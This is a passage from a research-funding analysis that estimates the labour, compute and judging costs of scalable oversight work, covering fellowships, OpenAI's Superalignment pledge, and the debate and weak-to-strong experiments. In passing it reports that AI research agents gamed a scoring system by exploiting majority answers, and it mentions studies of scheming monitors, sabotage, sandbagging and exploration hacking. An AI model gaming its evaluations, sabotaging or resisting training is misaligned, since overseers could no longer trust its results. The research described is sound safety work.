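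Mentors' time is a small part of the total, but more of it was taken from other research. Of the mentors who answered a survey, 74% said mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. Most scholars were not giving up safety research. When asked what they might have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same with one. They could choose more than one answer, so at most 37% would have been doing alignment research that winter.

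Most mentors work at the companies and institutes whose staff the report has already counted. Julian Michael, who led NYU's 2023 debate paper, mentored in this cohort. A total for the whole field should therefore add only the fellows' hours.

### What "oversight and control" contains

The worked example counts everything under the label, although most control research falls outside both definitions. MATS published a short description of every project from summer 2025, so readers can see what kinds of projects the label covers.

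The "Oversight & Control" track had 21 posters by 30 scholars. Most were about control or about what a model reveals in its written reasoning. For example, Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper built monitors to detect scheming, and Adam Newgas worked on a realistic test of whether a coding agent could sabotage its output.

Only one project clearly meets the narrow definition. In it, Emil Ryd used weak supervisors to train stronger models that were deliberately underperforming or sabotaging the task. This extends weak-to-strong training to a case the original experiments did not cover.

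Three more projects are close to scalable oversight. Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and Allison Qi studied how to get truthful answers from a model on tasks without human labels. Vishesh Saraswat checked code using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program is correct. Caleb Biddulph trained a model to write code that calls on a second, trusted model to carry out the task, which is somewhat similar to amplification. A generous count could include these five scholars and Ryd, for a total of six.

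The following figures assume ten weeks and three hours of mentoring a week, as in winter 2023–24:

| How to count the track | Scholars | Raw person-years | Discounted person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 30 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Half | 15 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| By project, generously | 6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| By project, narrow definition | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The choice of label changes the estimate by a factor of thirty, while the discount changes it by less than a factor of three. Counting half the track, which seems like a fair compromise, still gives more than twice the generous count.

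Other tracks also included some relevant work. In the evaluations track, Dipika Khullar and Jack Hopkins found that language models rate their own outputs as safer than identical content from another source. This finding matters to anyone who uses AI feedback in training. The poster list gives no sign that other tracks had enough relevant work to offset the control projects.

SPAR's tags have both faults. One of its two "scalable oversight" projects, led by Pascal Berrang and Luca Arnaboldi, tries to prove safety properties of guardrail models, which screen another AI system's output. Neither definition includes that work. The other, led by Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind, looks for ways people and AI systems can spot harmful conversations better together than either can alone. *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, a separate funding request on Manifund, says the team will also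 develop ways to delegate parts of the task. The project might fit the broad definition. Fin Moorhouse's project on how to train and evaluate AI systems at reasoning that is hard to verify is close to the central problem of scalable oversight, but its only tag is "philosophy of AI".

### What the fellows published

Papers are a useful check on these classifications, although they appear late. MATS's list of its fellows' publications includes a benchmark for comparing scalable oversight methods, with software for running the comparisons and a first experiment on debate. MATS has therefore produced at least some work on the four methods.

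The same list includes an April 2026 paper on exploration hacking, one of the ways a debate safety case could fail. Three of its four authors had presented the project eight months earlier in the "Oversight & Control" track. But the paper is about a model's resistance to training, a subject that neither definition includes. The eight-month gap also suggests that much of the work took place after the ten weeks that a cohort count would include.

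Akbir Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper on debate between language models may also have come out of MATS, since co-author Ethan Perez was a MATS mentor in autumn 2023. But his involvement does not show that MATS fellows worked on the paper, so it is not firm evidence of the programme's output or of the time fellows spent on research.

### All the programmes together

MATS had supported 446 fellows before its summer 2026 cohort, which brings the total to 566. If between 17% and 31% of them worked under the oversight and control label, as in the two cohorts described above, and the programme lasted ten to 12 weeks, they spent 21–45 person-years in the main phase. Extensions as large as the one in 2024 would nearly double that, to roughly 40–90. MATS's total alone would then be comparable to the low estimate of 50 person-years for all eight research teams since 2018.

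Nearly all of that disappears if the share is taken from the summer 2025 project descriptions. One scholar in 30 counts under the narrow definition, which gives about 1–3 person-years, and six in 30 count under the broader one, which gives 8–18. Because the narrow figure depends on one person, two more projects like Ryd's would have tripled it. The share may well have been higher in earlier cohorts, when NYU's debate researchers were among the mentors.

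Anthropic's pilot fellowship adds 5–7.5 person-years across all subjects, since each fellow worked for half a year. Anthropic gave scalable oversight as one of three example subjects. An equal split among the three would put 1.7–2.5 person-years into oversight, though there may have been other subjects, and some of this work would count only under a broad definition of oversight.

| Fellows' time, excluding mentors | Raw person-years | Discounted to a third |
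|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 1–5 | 0.5–2 |
| Generous count by project | 10–21 | 3–7 |

These totals cover MATS to summer 2026, Anthropic's pilot and one round of SPAR. They leave out Astra, which would add about 0.4 person-years for each fellow working on oversight. The most important omission is probably Anthropic's later cohorts, whose mentors include Leike, Bowman and Burns. Every ten fellows contribute 3.3 raw person-years in four months, so if a large share of them worked with any of these three, a few cohorts could double the narrow estimate.

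## Compute and paid human judges

Salary and grant figures don't show how much oversight research spending goes to computing time for experiments or to wages for the debaters and judges who take part in them. Companies rarely publish either amount. The largest compute figure cited for the field comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, and it is a poor guide to how much researchers used.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

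When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The pledge presumably covered capacity OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. It excluded anything the company bought later, so it became a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew.

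OpenAI's pledge was for work on the problem as a whole rather than for the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, for example by scaling up new methods for deployment. It described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as separate.

The survey of safety research agendas for 2023 guessed, without explanation, that the pledge was worth about $100 million. That implies OpenAI had secured about $500 million of computing, which may be too low. Earlier that year, Microsoft had agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, partly as cloud computing. If $2 billion of that counted as secured compute, the pledge was worth $400 million. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made and thought it probably exceeded all previous spending on alignment research.

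Scalable oversight would have received only part of the money in any case, because OpenAI's plan also covered generalization, robustness, automated interpretability and adversarial testing. If $100 million had been split equally among the five areas, scalable oversight and generalization, the two that best fit the narrow definition, would have received a combined $40 million.

The pledge also had no timetable. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. With $500 million of secured compute, they have very different values over the ten months the team existed:

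| Reading of the pledge | Value per year | Value over ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | $100 million | $83 million |
| 5% a year for four years | $25 million | $21 million |
| 1–2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | $5–10 million, then $70–85 million | $4–8 million |

On the first reading, the pledge was worth $400 million in total, and the survey's figure would cover only one year of it.

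### What the team received

About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made these decisions, and Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals.

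Five of the sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

All the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But when Leike resigned, he said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A TechCrunch report that OODA Loop reposted quotes a team member as saying that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. This person may have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

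It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. A small allocation in the first year fits the third reading, and the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could also count compute that other teams used on the problem. But it dissolved the team it had called its chief bet, and it does not appear to have published how much compute it has used since.

An estimate of resources should count the compute researchers used and leave out compute that OpenAI promised but kept for other purposes. Counting the full $100 million would probably overstate Superalignment's contribution at least tenfold. The team's experiments are a better basis for the estimate.

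### What the weak-to-strong experiments cost

The team's best-known project was the 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

Results varied widely by task. On the preference data, strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. On chess, they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues then trained a chain of models, each labelling data for the next size up. This helped on chess, made little difference on the language tasks and didn't help on the preference data.

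The cost of the computing depends on how many models they trained and how much data each one saw. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so assume that 300 billion parameters are active for each token. Assume also that a training run covers 20,000 examples of 250 tokens, twice, which makes 10 million tokens:

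6 × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

An Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip at the time, can perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is typical in practice:

1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ (1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 144,000 seconds, or 40 hours

At a rental price of $2 an hour, one run costs $80.

The next step is to count the runs. If the models came in eight sizes, the largest had seven possible supervisors. Two training methods for each supervisor, plus one run on correct labels, make 15 runs per dataset:

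24 datasets × 15 runs × $80 = $28,800

Together, the smaller student models cost less than half as much as the largest one, because each has roughly a third as many parameters as the next size up. Including them brings the total cost of the published results to about $40,000.

Researchers also run many experiments that never appear in a paper. Burns and colleagues kept the cost of these down by leaving out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods. A sweep of the remaining models and tasks would have cost about $5,600. If they ran the equivalent of 10 to 50 sweeps, development cost $56,000–280,000, and the whole project cost roughly $100,000–320,000.

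This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, since the size of GPT-4 and the amount of data are both guesses. That widens the range to between $30,000 and $1 million. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the models. That is reasonable for OpenAI, which would have trained GPT-4 anyway, but an outside group could not have run the same experiment at any price.

Even $1 million is only 1% of the pledge's value as guessed in the survey. The team may have needed much more compute than its published experiments used, because those were the experiments it had enough compute to run. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

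About 40% of the team worked on the weak-to-strong paper. If the rest used compute at the same rate, the whole team used $250,000–800,000 worth in ten months. A generous upper limit is $10 million, about half of what the team would have received at 5% a year. The narrow share is then between $100,000 (a cheap version of the weak-to-strong study alone) and $5 million (half of the upper limit). I would guess it was nearer the bottom.

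### Debates between language models

Debate experiments used little compute for several years because the models were not good enough. Leike wrote in an online comment in July 2023 that language models had not been able to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little more in the early days of GPT-4. He also thought researchers had lost interest in toy problems and in experiments with only human participants.

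By 2024 the models had improved enough for two large studies. In the first, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about short stories. Two debaters with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a judge without access chose between them. Model judges got 76% right after a debate and 48% without one, while human judges got 88% and 60%. The debaters included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1.

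Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each statement and keep the one a model preferred. This made judges more accurate, which is encouraging for debate because more persuasive debaters could have made lies more convincing instead. Generating and comparing the extra versions uses much more compute per debate.

If a debater reads 8,000 tokens per turn, including the story, and writes 300, a debate with six turns and a verdict costs about 60 cents at GPT-4 Turbo's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Generating 16 versions of every statement and scoring each one with a model raises the cost to a little over $3 per debate. At those rates, 10,000 debates would cost $6,000–33,000. Failed prompts and repeated runs might bring the study's total to between $10,000 and $100,000.

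The other study was Google DeepMind's test of weak models as judges, which had mixed results (see the section on teams). Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested the judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading, with 128 questions each. They made about five million calls to language models, or more than 4,000 per question, because they tried many combinations of debaters, judges and rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main debater, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

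The researchers compared debate with other methods, including consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge questions it. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's side at random. This result is weaker than it may appear, because a consultant on the wrong side has no opponent to expose its mistakes.

A call to Gemini 1.5 Pro with 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens would have cost an outside customer just over one cent in mid-2024. Calls to the smaller judges would have cost much less. Five million calls at a third of a cent to two cents each would have cost $17,000–100,000. Google's own cost was probably lower, since it runs the models on its own chips.

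None of these experiments trained the debaters through reinforcement learning, which the original 2018 proposal envisaged. Such training is much more expensive because every step requires complete debates. At the same 60 cents each, one million debates would cost $600,000, excluding the cost of updating the model. Google DeepMind's unpublished debate work could therefore have used more compute than all the published studies combined.

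### Paying people to judge

Julian Michael and colleagues at NYU ran the 2023 version of the short-story experiment with people in every role. Debaters could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it, while the judge saw only their arguments and those quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

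Each debate of this kind involves two debaters and a judge. If each debater needs an hour to read the story and write arguments, and the judge needs half an hour, a debate takes 2.5 hours of paid work, or about $63 at $25 an hour. A study with 300 debates would cost about $19,000 and use 750 hours, or 0.4 person-years. The estimate for NYU's team already includes any participants who were also authors.

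Khan and colleagues' later study needed far less human time because language models did the debating. At the same wage, a 20-minute judgement costs about $8. A thousand judgements would cost $9,000–12,000, including the debaters' compute.

| Debaters | Judge | Paid human time per debate | Cost per debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Person | 2.5 hours | $63 |
| Language models | Person | 20 minutes | $9–12 |
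| Language models | Language model | None | $0.60–3.30 |

The times and wages in the table are assumptions, so the costs could be off by a factor of two or three, but their ranking is more reliable. Replacing human debaters saves most of the money, and replacing the judge saves most of what is left.

Researchers also save time when their experiments don't need human participants. Burns and colleagues listed fast feedback among the advantages of their method, since nobody has to recruit participants or wait for them to finish. A researcher using model judges can run a debate experiment overnight and change the rules the next morning, while testing the same change with human judges might take weeks.

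Using model judges saves money but gives weaker evidence about how well people would judge. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were 12 percentage points more accurate than model judges, both with and without debate. Debate improved accuracy by 28 points for both groups, which is some reason to trust model judges for comparing methods. But this result comes from one task, and people may have weaknesses that models lack, such as fatigue during long arguments.

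Participants' wages have been a small part of the field's costs so far because ordinary readers could do the tasks. Even a programme that ran 50 all-human debates a week would spend only about $160,000 a year on wages. Harder tasks would cost more to judge. If a software engineer charged $100 an hour and took two hours to judge an argument about a large program, 1,000 judgements would cost $200,000. Studies of oversight for expert work could therefore spend more on judges than on computing.

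### AI agents as oversight researchers

AI systems have now begun to do some of the research themselves, as OpenAI had hoped when it set up Superalignment.

Anthropic researchers tested a small version of this idea on weak-to-strong training in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model with only a weak model's labels. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and analyse the results in its own isolated workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate system for scoring.

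The models were tiny by current standards. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The main task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, had been the hardest one for Burns and colleagues.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five further days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that this includes the agents' tokens and model training.

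The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also adapting methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which let them choose methods that happened to do well on that test.

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. That method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, but here it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so. The study shows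 that agents can make rapid progress on a small benchmark, but it offers little evidence that the results help with the models companies sell.

People still did a good deal of the work. The agents made faster progress when the researchers gave each one a different direction to explore. Otherwise, most soon converged on a few similar ideas. The researchers also had to detect cheating by the agents. On the mathematics test, for instance, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak model's labels. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

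These results make counts of people harder to interpret. At 1,840 working hours a year, 800 agent-hours equal 0.43 person-years, about as much as the paid time in the hypothetical NYU study. Nine agents running continuously for a year would log about 79,000 hours, or 43 person-years, for $1.7 million. That is close to the low estimate of 50 person-years for the eight main research teams since 2018, so a single project could roughly double the field's apparent labour without adding any researchers.

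It is better to record agents' work as a compute cost than to add agent-hours to person-years. An agent-hour can be more useful than a researcher's hour on a task with an automatic score, but almost useless on a question nobody knows how to score. Agents also repeat one another's work. Person-years are better limited to the people who set the problem, build the tests and check the results. In this study, some of those people were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so part of their time should be counted under fellowships.

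This method gives a sensible total for spending, but it makes staff numbers a worse measure of research effort. Five people wrote the paper, so it would look like any other five-person project in a count of authors. If agents become common, the field could produce more results per researcher. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint to move from thinking up and running experiments to designing good tests for them. The work of people who can design those tests would then matter more, even as their share of total hours fell.

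A later Anthropic study suggests that agents can also do related safety work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten alignment failures without making the models less capable. On deception, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for human researchers. The fixes worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours, for a total of at most 224 hours.

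Most of that work probably falls outside both definitions of scalable oversight, because it fixes known faults rather than supervising tasks people cannot judge. It matters here because the same agents can do both kinds of work. A company can move them from weak-to-strong training to research on deception by giving them a new problem and a new test, without hiring or retraining anyone. If the company is willing to spend compute on safety, it can therefore redirect the compute it spends on agents much more easily than a researcher with five years' experience of debate.

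## What the total since 2018 comes to

Scalable oversight research under the narrow definition has probably cost about $57 million since 2018, not counting the shares that companies give their staff. It took about 119 person-years. The broad definition roughly doubles both figures. Most of the inputs are estimates or guesses, and the narrow total could plausibly be from $25 million to $110 million.

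The formula is simple:

total cost = (person-years × cost per person-year) + compute + human judging

The person-years come mainly from the estimates for the eight teams, and the last two terms build on the section about compute and paid judges. Company researchers cost more than others, so the two groups need separate rates. All of 2026 is included, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

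### Why grants and stipends stay out of the sum

Grants and stipends mostly pay for people whose time is already in the total. If a university spent a £340,000 grant (about $450,000) from the Alignment Project on one researcher who costs $300,000 a year, the grant would cover 18 months of work. The formula already includes that work as 1.5 person-years at $300,000, or $450,000, so adding the grant would count the same money twice and give $900,000. Adding a fellow's stipend would cause the same error. Grant money spent on chips or on paying people to judge debates belongs in the compute or judging term.

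The same money can also appear more than once in funding records. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of the annual survey of research agendas, lists $5.3 million for Redwood Research's work on control and $5.3 million for its work on detecting anomalies. Both figures are the whole organisation's budget, so adding up the column counts that budget twice.

Grants are still a useful check on the estimate. In the central estimate, researchers outside the companies cost $6 million from 2023 to 2026. The government paid about $2 million of that for staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so grants would have had to cover roughly $4 million. The seven commitments in the section on grants imply $3.5–22 million of narrow funding, counting Resolution's grant only for the months it has run. The $4 million falls within that range, but the range is so wide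 that this is a weak test.

The formula does miss one real cost, the time grantmakers spend choosing projects.

### What a person-year costs

Nobody seems to have published a standard cost for a year of safety research at a non-profit. The 2023 survey gives both staff and money for a few groups, though, and dividing one by the other gives a rough figure:

| Group | FTEs | Money | Per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
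| Groups that evaluate models | 63 | About $20 million | $320,000 |
| Redwood Research | 12.5 | $5.3 million | $420,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 15 | £3.4 million | $300,000 |
| EleutherAI, interpretability | 12 | $2 million | $170,000 |

Several of these numbers are the reviewers' own guesses. EleutherAI also had about 50 part-time volunteers, which helps explain its low figure. Smaller entries are less useful because they often record a single grant instead of a budget. For example, the two people working on supervising AIs that improve AIs had about $100,000 between them and may have had other income.

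These costs are well above what researchers earn. A commenter on *Quant model for AI safety donations* pointed out that a researcher's cost includes administration and office space as well as pay. Another noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on alignment theory, planned to spend about half of its 2019 budget on research personnel. At that ratio, a researcher who earns $150,000 costs $300,000. McAleese guessed that £110,000, or just under $150,000, would probably pay for at least one FTE, so that is a sensible low value. For non-profits, universities and AISI, the central value is $300,000 and the high value is $400,000.

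Company pay is better known, but only for OpenAI in recent years. Salaries for many roles there start at over $200,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). If a typical researcher earns $250,000 in cash and overheads double that amount, a person-year costs $500,000. The low and high values for a person-year are $300,000 and $800,000.

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Fore, citing the Wall Street Journal. Including stock brings the cost of a person-year to about $2 million. Researchers may well get more than the average. Some of OpenAI's research and engineering staff also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech.

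The main estimate leaves out pay in shares, but the sensitivity analysis includes it. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million is a poor guide for 2025 because the company staff in that year's narrow count all worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose averages are not available here. It is also too high for 2018. Google's average before it went public, about $250,000 in today's money, is a more plausible stand-in for the early years.

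### The central estimate, line by line

The narrow estimate uses the following inputs. A "sourced" value follows from published figures after rounding, even if those figures are rough. An "assumed" value depends on at least one guess made here or in an earlier section.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years at companies | 33 | 72 | 111 | Assumed (shares of teams' time) |
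| Person-years at the other four teams | 17 | 32 | 46 | Assumed (time per author or team) |
| Person-years elsewhere, including fellows | 0 | 15 | 30 | Assumed |
| Cost outside companies | $150,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | Sourced |
| Cash cost at companies | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | Assumed (from starting salaries) |
| Compute | $0.2 million | $5.3 million | $22.5 million | Assumed |
| Human judging | $0.5 million | $1.9 million | $5 million | Assumed |

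The central estimate of person-years for each of the eight teams is the midpoint of its range. Two headcounts suggest that these estimates are about right. Kahn reports that about 25 people remained on OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company closed it, which is the midpoint of the 20–30 people assumed in estimating the team's person-years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists New York University's alignment group with five full-time-equivalent staff from 2022 to 2024, or at most 15 person-years. The midpoint for the group's debate research is 5.5 person-years, a plausible share given that the group had other projects.

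The extra 15 person-years cover fellows, researchers at other universities, independent researchers and anyone at OpenAI who continued this work after May 2024. Fellows cost less than $300,000 a year, but the narrow count includes too few of them to change the total much.

Compute spending is harder to estimate. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, says Superalignment got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. That fits the lowest reading of the pledge, worth $4–8 million over the team's ten months. If a quarter to a half of this went to narrow work, as assumed for staff time, the total is $1–4 million. The central estimate uses $2 million because old chips are cheaper. This is more than the team's published experiments would suggest, but the team kept asking for more compute, so it probably used what it had.

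The central estimate of $3 million for 2025–2026 would pay for five million training debates at 60 cents each. That number of debates is a guess at the scale of Google DeepMind's unpublished work. The judging figures are based on the assumption that two programmes each ran 50 all-human debates a week until 2020, and that only one did after that.

| Central narrow case | 2018–2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 | Total |
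|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company person-years | 14 | 12 | 25 | 21 | 72 |
| Other person-years | 16 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 47 |
| Company staff at $500,000, $ million | 7.0 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 36.0 |
| Other staff at $300,000, $ million | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 14.1 |
| Compute, $ million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Human judging, $ million | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| **Total, $ million** | **12.9** | **9.8** | **17.2** | **17.4** | **57.3** |

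Staff account for $50 million of the $57 million. Every figure in this table is assumed except the $300,000 rate.

### The broad definition

No team has published how much of its time goes to work that only the broad definition includes, so the broad estimate is the narrow one multiplied by an assumed 1.5 (low), 2 (central) or 3 (high). Narrow work is probably half to three quarters of Google DeepMind's oversight research, which implies a multiplier of 1.3 to 2. The reading lists in Arb Research's 2025 survey suggest about 3.

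| Cost, $ million | Narrow: low | Narrow: central | Narrow: high | Broad: low | Broad: central | Broad: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 4 | 13 | 28 | 6 | 26 | 84 |
| 2021–2022 | 2 | 10 | 23 | 4 | 20 | 68 |
| 2023–2024 | 4 | 17 | 44 | 5 | 34 | 133 |
| 2025–2026 | 3 | 17 | 52 | 5 | 35 | 155 |
| **Total** | **13** | **57** | **147** | **20** | **115** | **440** |

All the costs in this table depend on assumed inputs. Using a single multiplier is also crude. It is probably too high for 2018–2020, when there was little work on AI feedback, and far too low for the Alignment Research Center. The center has had about four FTEs since 2021, or 24 person-years. If a quarter to a half of its work is theory of oversight, it contributes 6–12 person-years under the broad definition, whereas doubling its narrow midpoint gives only two.

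McAleese's counts for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic allow a better check for the companies. If the counts rose steadily from 55 in 2022 to 85 in 2025 and then stayed there, the three companies put 365 person-years into safety from 2022 through 2026. Delaney and colleagues classed 39% of these companies' safety papers as work on human feedback. If staff time was split the same way, that work took 142 person-years. This should be close to a ceiling on broad oversight work, since it includes ordinary RLHF.

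The central broad case has about 107 company person-years for 2022–2026, safely below the ceiling. The high case has about 250, which is above it. McAleese probably undercounted DeepMind, but adding 20 people there in every year would raise the ceiling only to about 180. The $440 million is therefore not a realistic estimate of what the broad work cost in cash.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the central narrow case and leaves the rest alone.

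| Input | Change | New total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Count all $100 million as promised | 155 |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Count two of its five research areas | 95 |
| Definition | Broad, with a multiplier of 1.5 to 3 | 86–172 |
| Company shares | Include them | 114 |
| Cash cost at companies | $300,000 to $800,000 | 43–79 |
| Company person-years | 33 to 111 | 38–77 |
| All compute, as used | $0.2 million to $22.5 million | 52–75 |
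| Cost outside companies | $150,000 to $400,000 | 50–62 |
| People outside the eight teams | 0 to 30 person-years | 53–62 |

Counting the full pledge would nearly triple the total, but the team apparently never received the compute that would make up almost two thirds of the new figure.

The line for company shares uses assumed values of $250,000 per person-year up to 2022, $750,000 in 2023–2024 and $1.5 million after that. Only the last figure has a direct source, and that source covers a different company than the estimate needs. Including shares could plausibly double the total, as switching to the broad definition does. Shares are a cost to existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink, but they do not come out of a research budget as salaries do.

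The estimate of company person-years affects the total less than these choices do, but more than most of the measurements do. Its range comes mostly from not knowing how Google DeepMind and Anthropic divide their researchers' time. At Anthropic, for instance, counting 20% of the safety staff instead of 5% adds about 23 person-years, or $11 million.

Using the broad definition, including shares and counting the whole pledge gives about $324 million, nearly six times the central estimate. All three choices are about what to count and require no new evidence about who did the research, so a total can't be interpreted without knowing which choices produced it.

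### Why the lowest and highest totals are too extreme

The low total of $13 million is right only if every input is at its low value. If six inputs are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of being that low, the chance that all six are that low is one in a million. The high total is unlikely for the same reason, since it requires every input to be at its high value.

A standard way to combine independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

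combined error = √(*e*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *e*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

Using the low cash cost for company staff, for example, reduces the central total by $14.4 million, and using the low number of company person-years reduces it by $19.5 million. These reductions add up to $34 million, but combining them with the formula gives $24 million. Applying the formula to all the inputs narrows the range from $13–147 million to about $31–90 million. For the broad definition, it narrows the range from $20–440 million to about $55–200 million.

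These ranges somewhat understate the uncertainty because the errors are not fully independent. If researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic earn more than assumed, staff at the non-profits that compete with them for hires probably do too. Allowing for this widens the narrow range to perhaps $25–110 million. That covers only errors in the inputs, so company shares and the unused part of OpenAI's pledge would add to it.

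## How large the opportunity cost is

In the ordinary sense, the narrow field has cost about 119 person-years and $57 million since 2018. Its opportunity cost is a different number, because it depends on what the same people would have done instead:

opportunity cost = total effort × redirectable share × (value per unit of the best alternative − value per unit of the work done)

Suppose researchers spent 400 person-years on oversight and half of that time could have gone to other safety work. If a person-year of the alternative is worth 1 and a person-year of oversight research is worth 0.4, then:

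400 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 120

Safety research is then as badly off as if 120 person-years of the alternative had never happened.

Four hundred person-years is more than the central estimate under either definition. With the other assumptions unchanged, the narrow estimate of 119 person-years gives a loss of 36, and the broad estimate of 238 gives 71. In money, the narrow range of $25–110 million gives a loss of about $8–33 million. But the other assumptions matter at least as much as the total:

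| Assumption, for 119 person-years | Loss in person-years |
|---|---|
| Half redirectable, oversight worth 0.4 | 36 |
| Nothing redirectable | 0 |
| Half redirectable, oversight worth 1 | 0 |
| Half redirectable, oversight worth 1.3 | −18 |
| Half redirectable, oversight worth −0.2 | 71 |

A negative loss means a gain. In the last row, the research did harm, so the loss is larger than the 60 person-years that could have moved to other work.

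### What companies use

Bodkin and colleagues could point to no documented case, as of 2026, of a frontier company using protocols from oversight research in production. This is the main evidence that the research has been worth little, but it is weak by itself because companies don't document everything they do.

Google DeepMind's record strengthens this argument. Shah and Farquhar list several of their team's projects that have reached production, including probes that detect misuse of Gemini from its internal activity and monitors for the AI agents that Google runs internally. They don't report any product that uses debate, the oversight group's main project, though they would have had good reason to mention one.

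Critique models have a better record. In June 2024, OpenAI's oversight researchers published CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code and described them to human raters. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say CriticGPT shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their automated reviewer can search a whole code base and run the code. It checks every change that OpenAI's engineers propose, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

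The step from research to product required different priorities. A research critic does well by finding as many bugs as possible, but engineers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore wanted comments that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has an even chance of being right, takes five minutes to check and wastes another ten minutes if it is wrong. Checking it saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes if the bug would have taken up an hour, but loses an average of eight minutes if the bug would have taken up only four.

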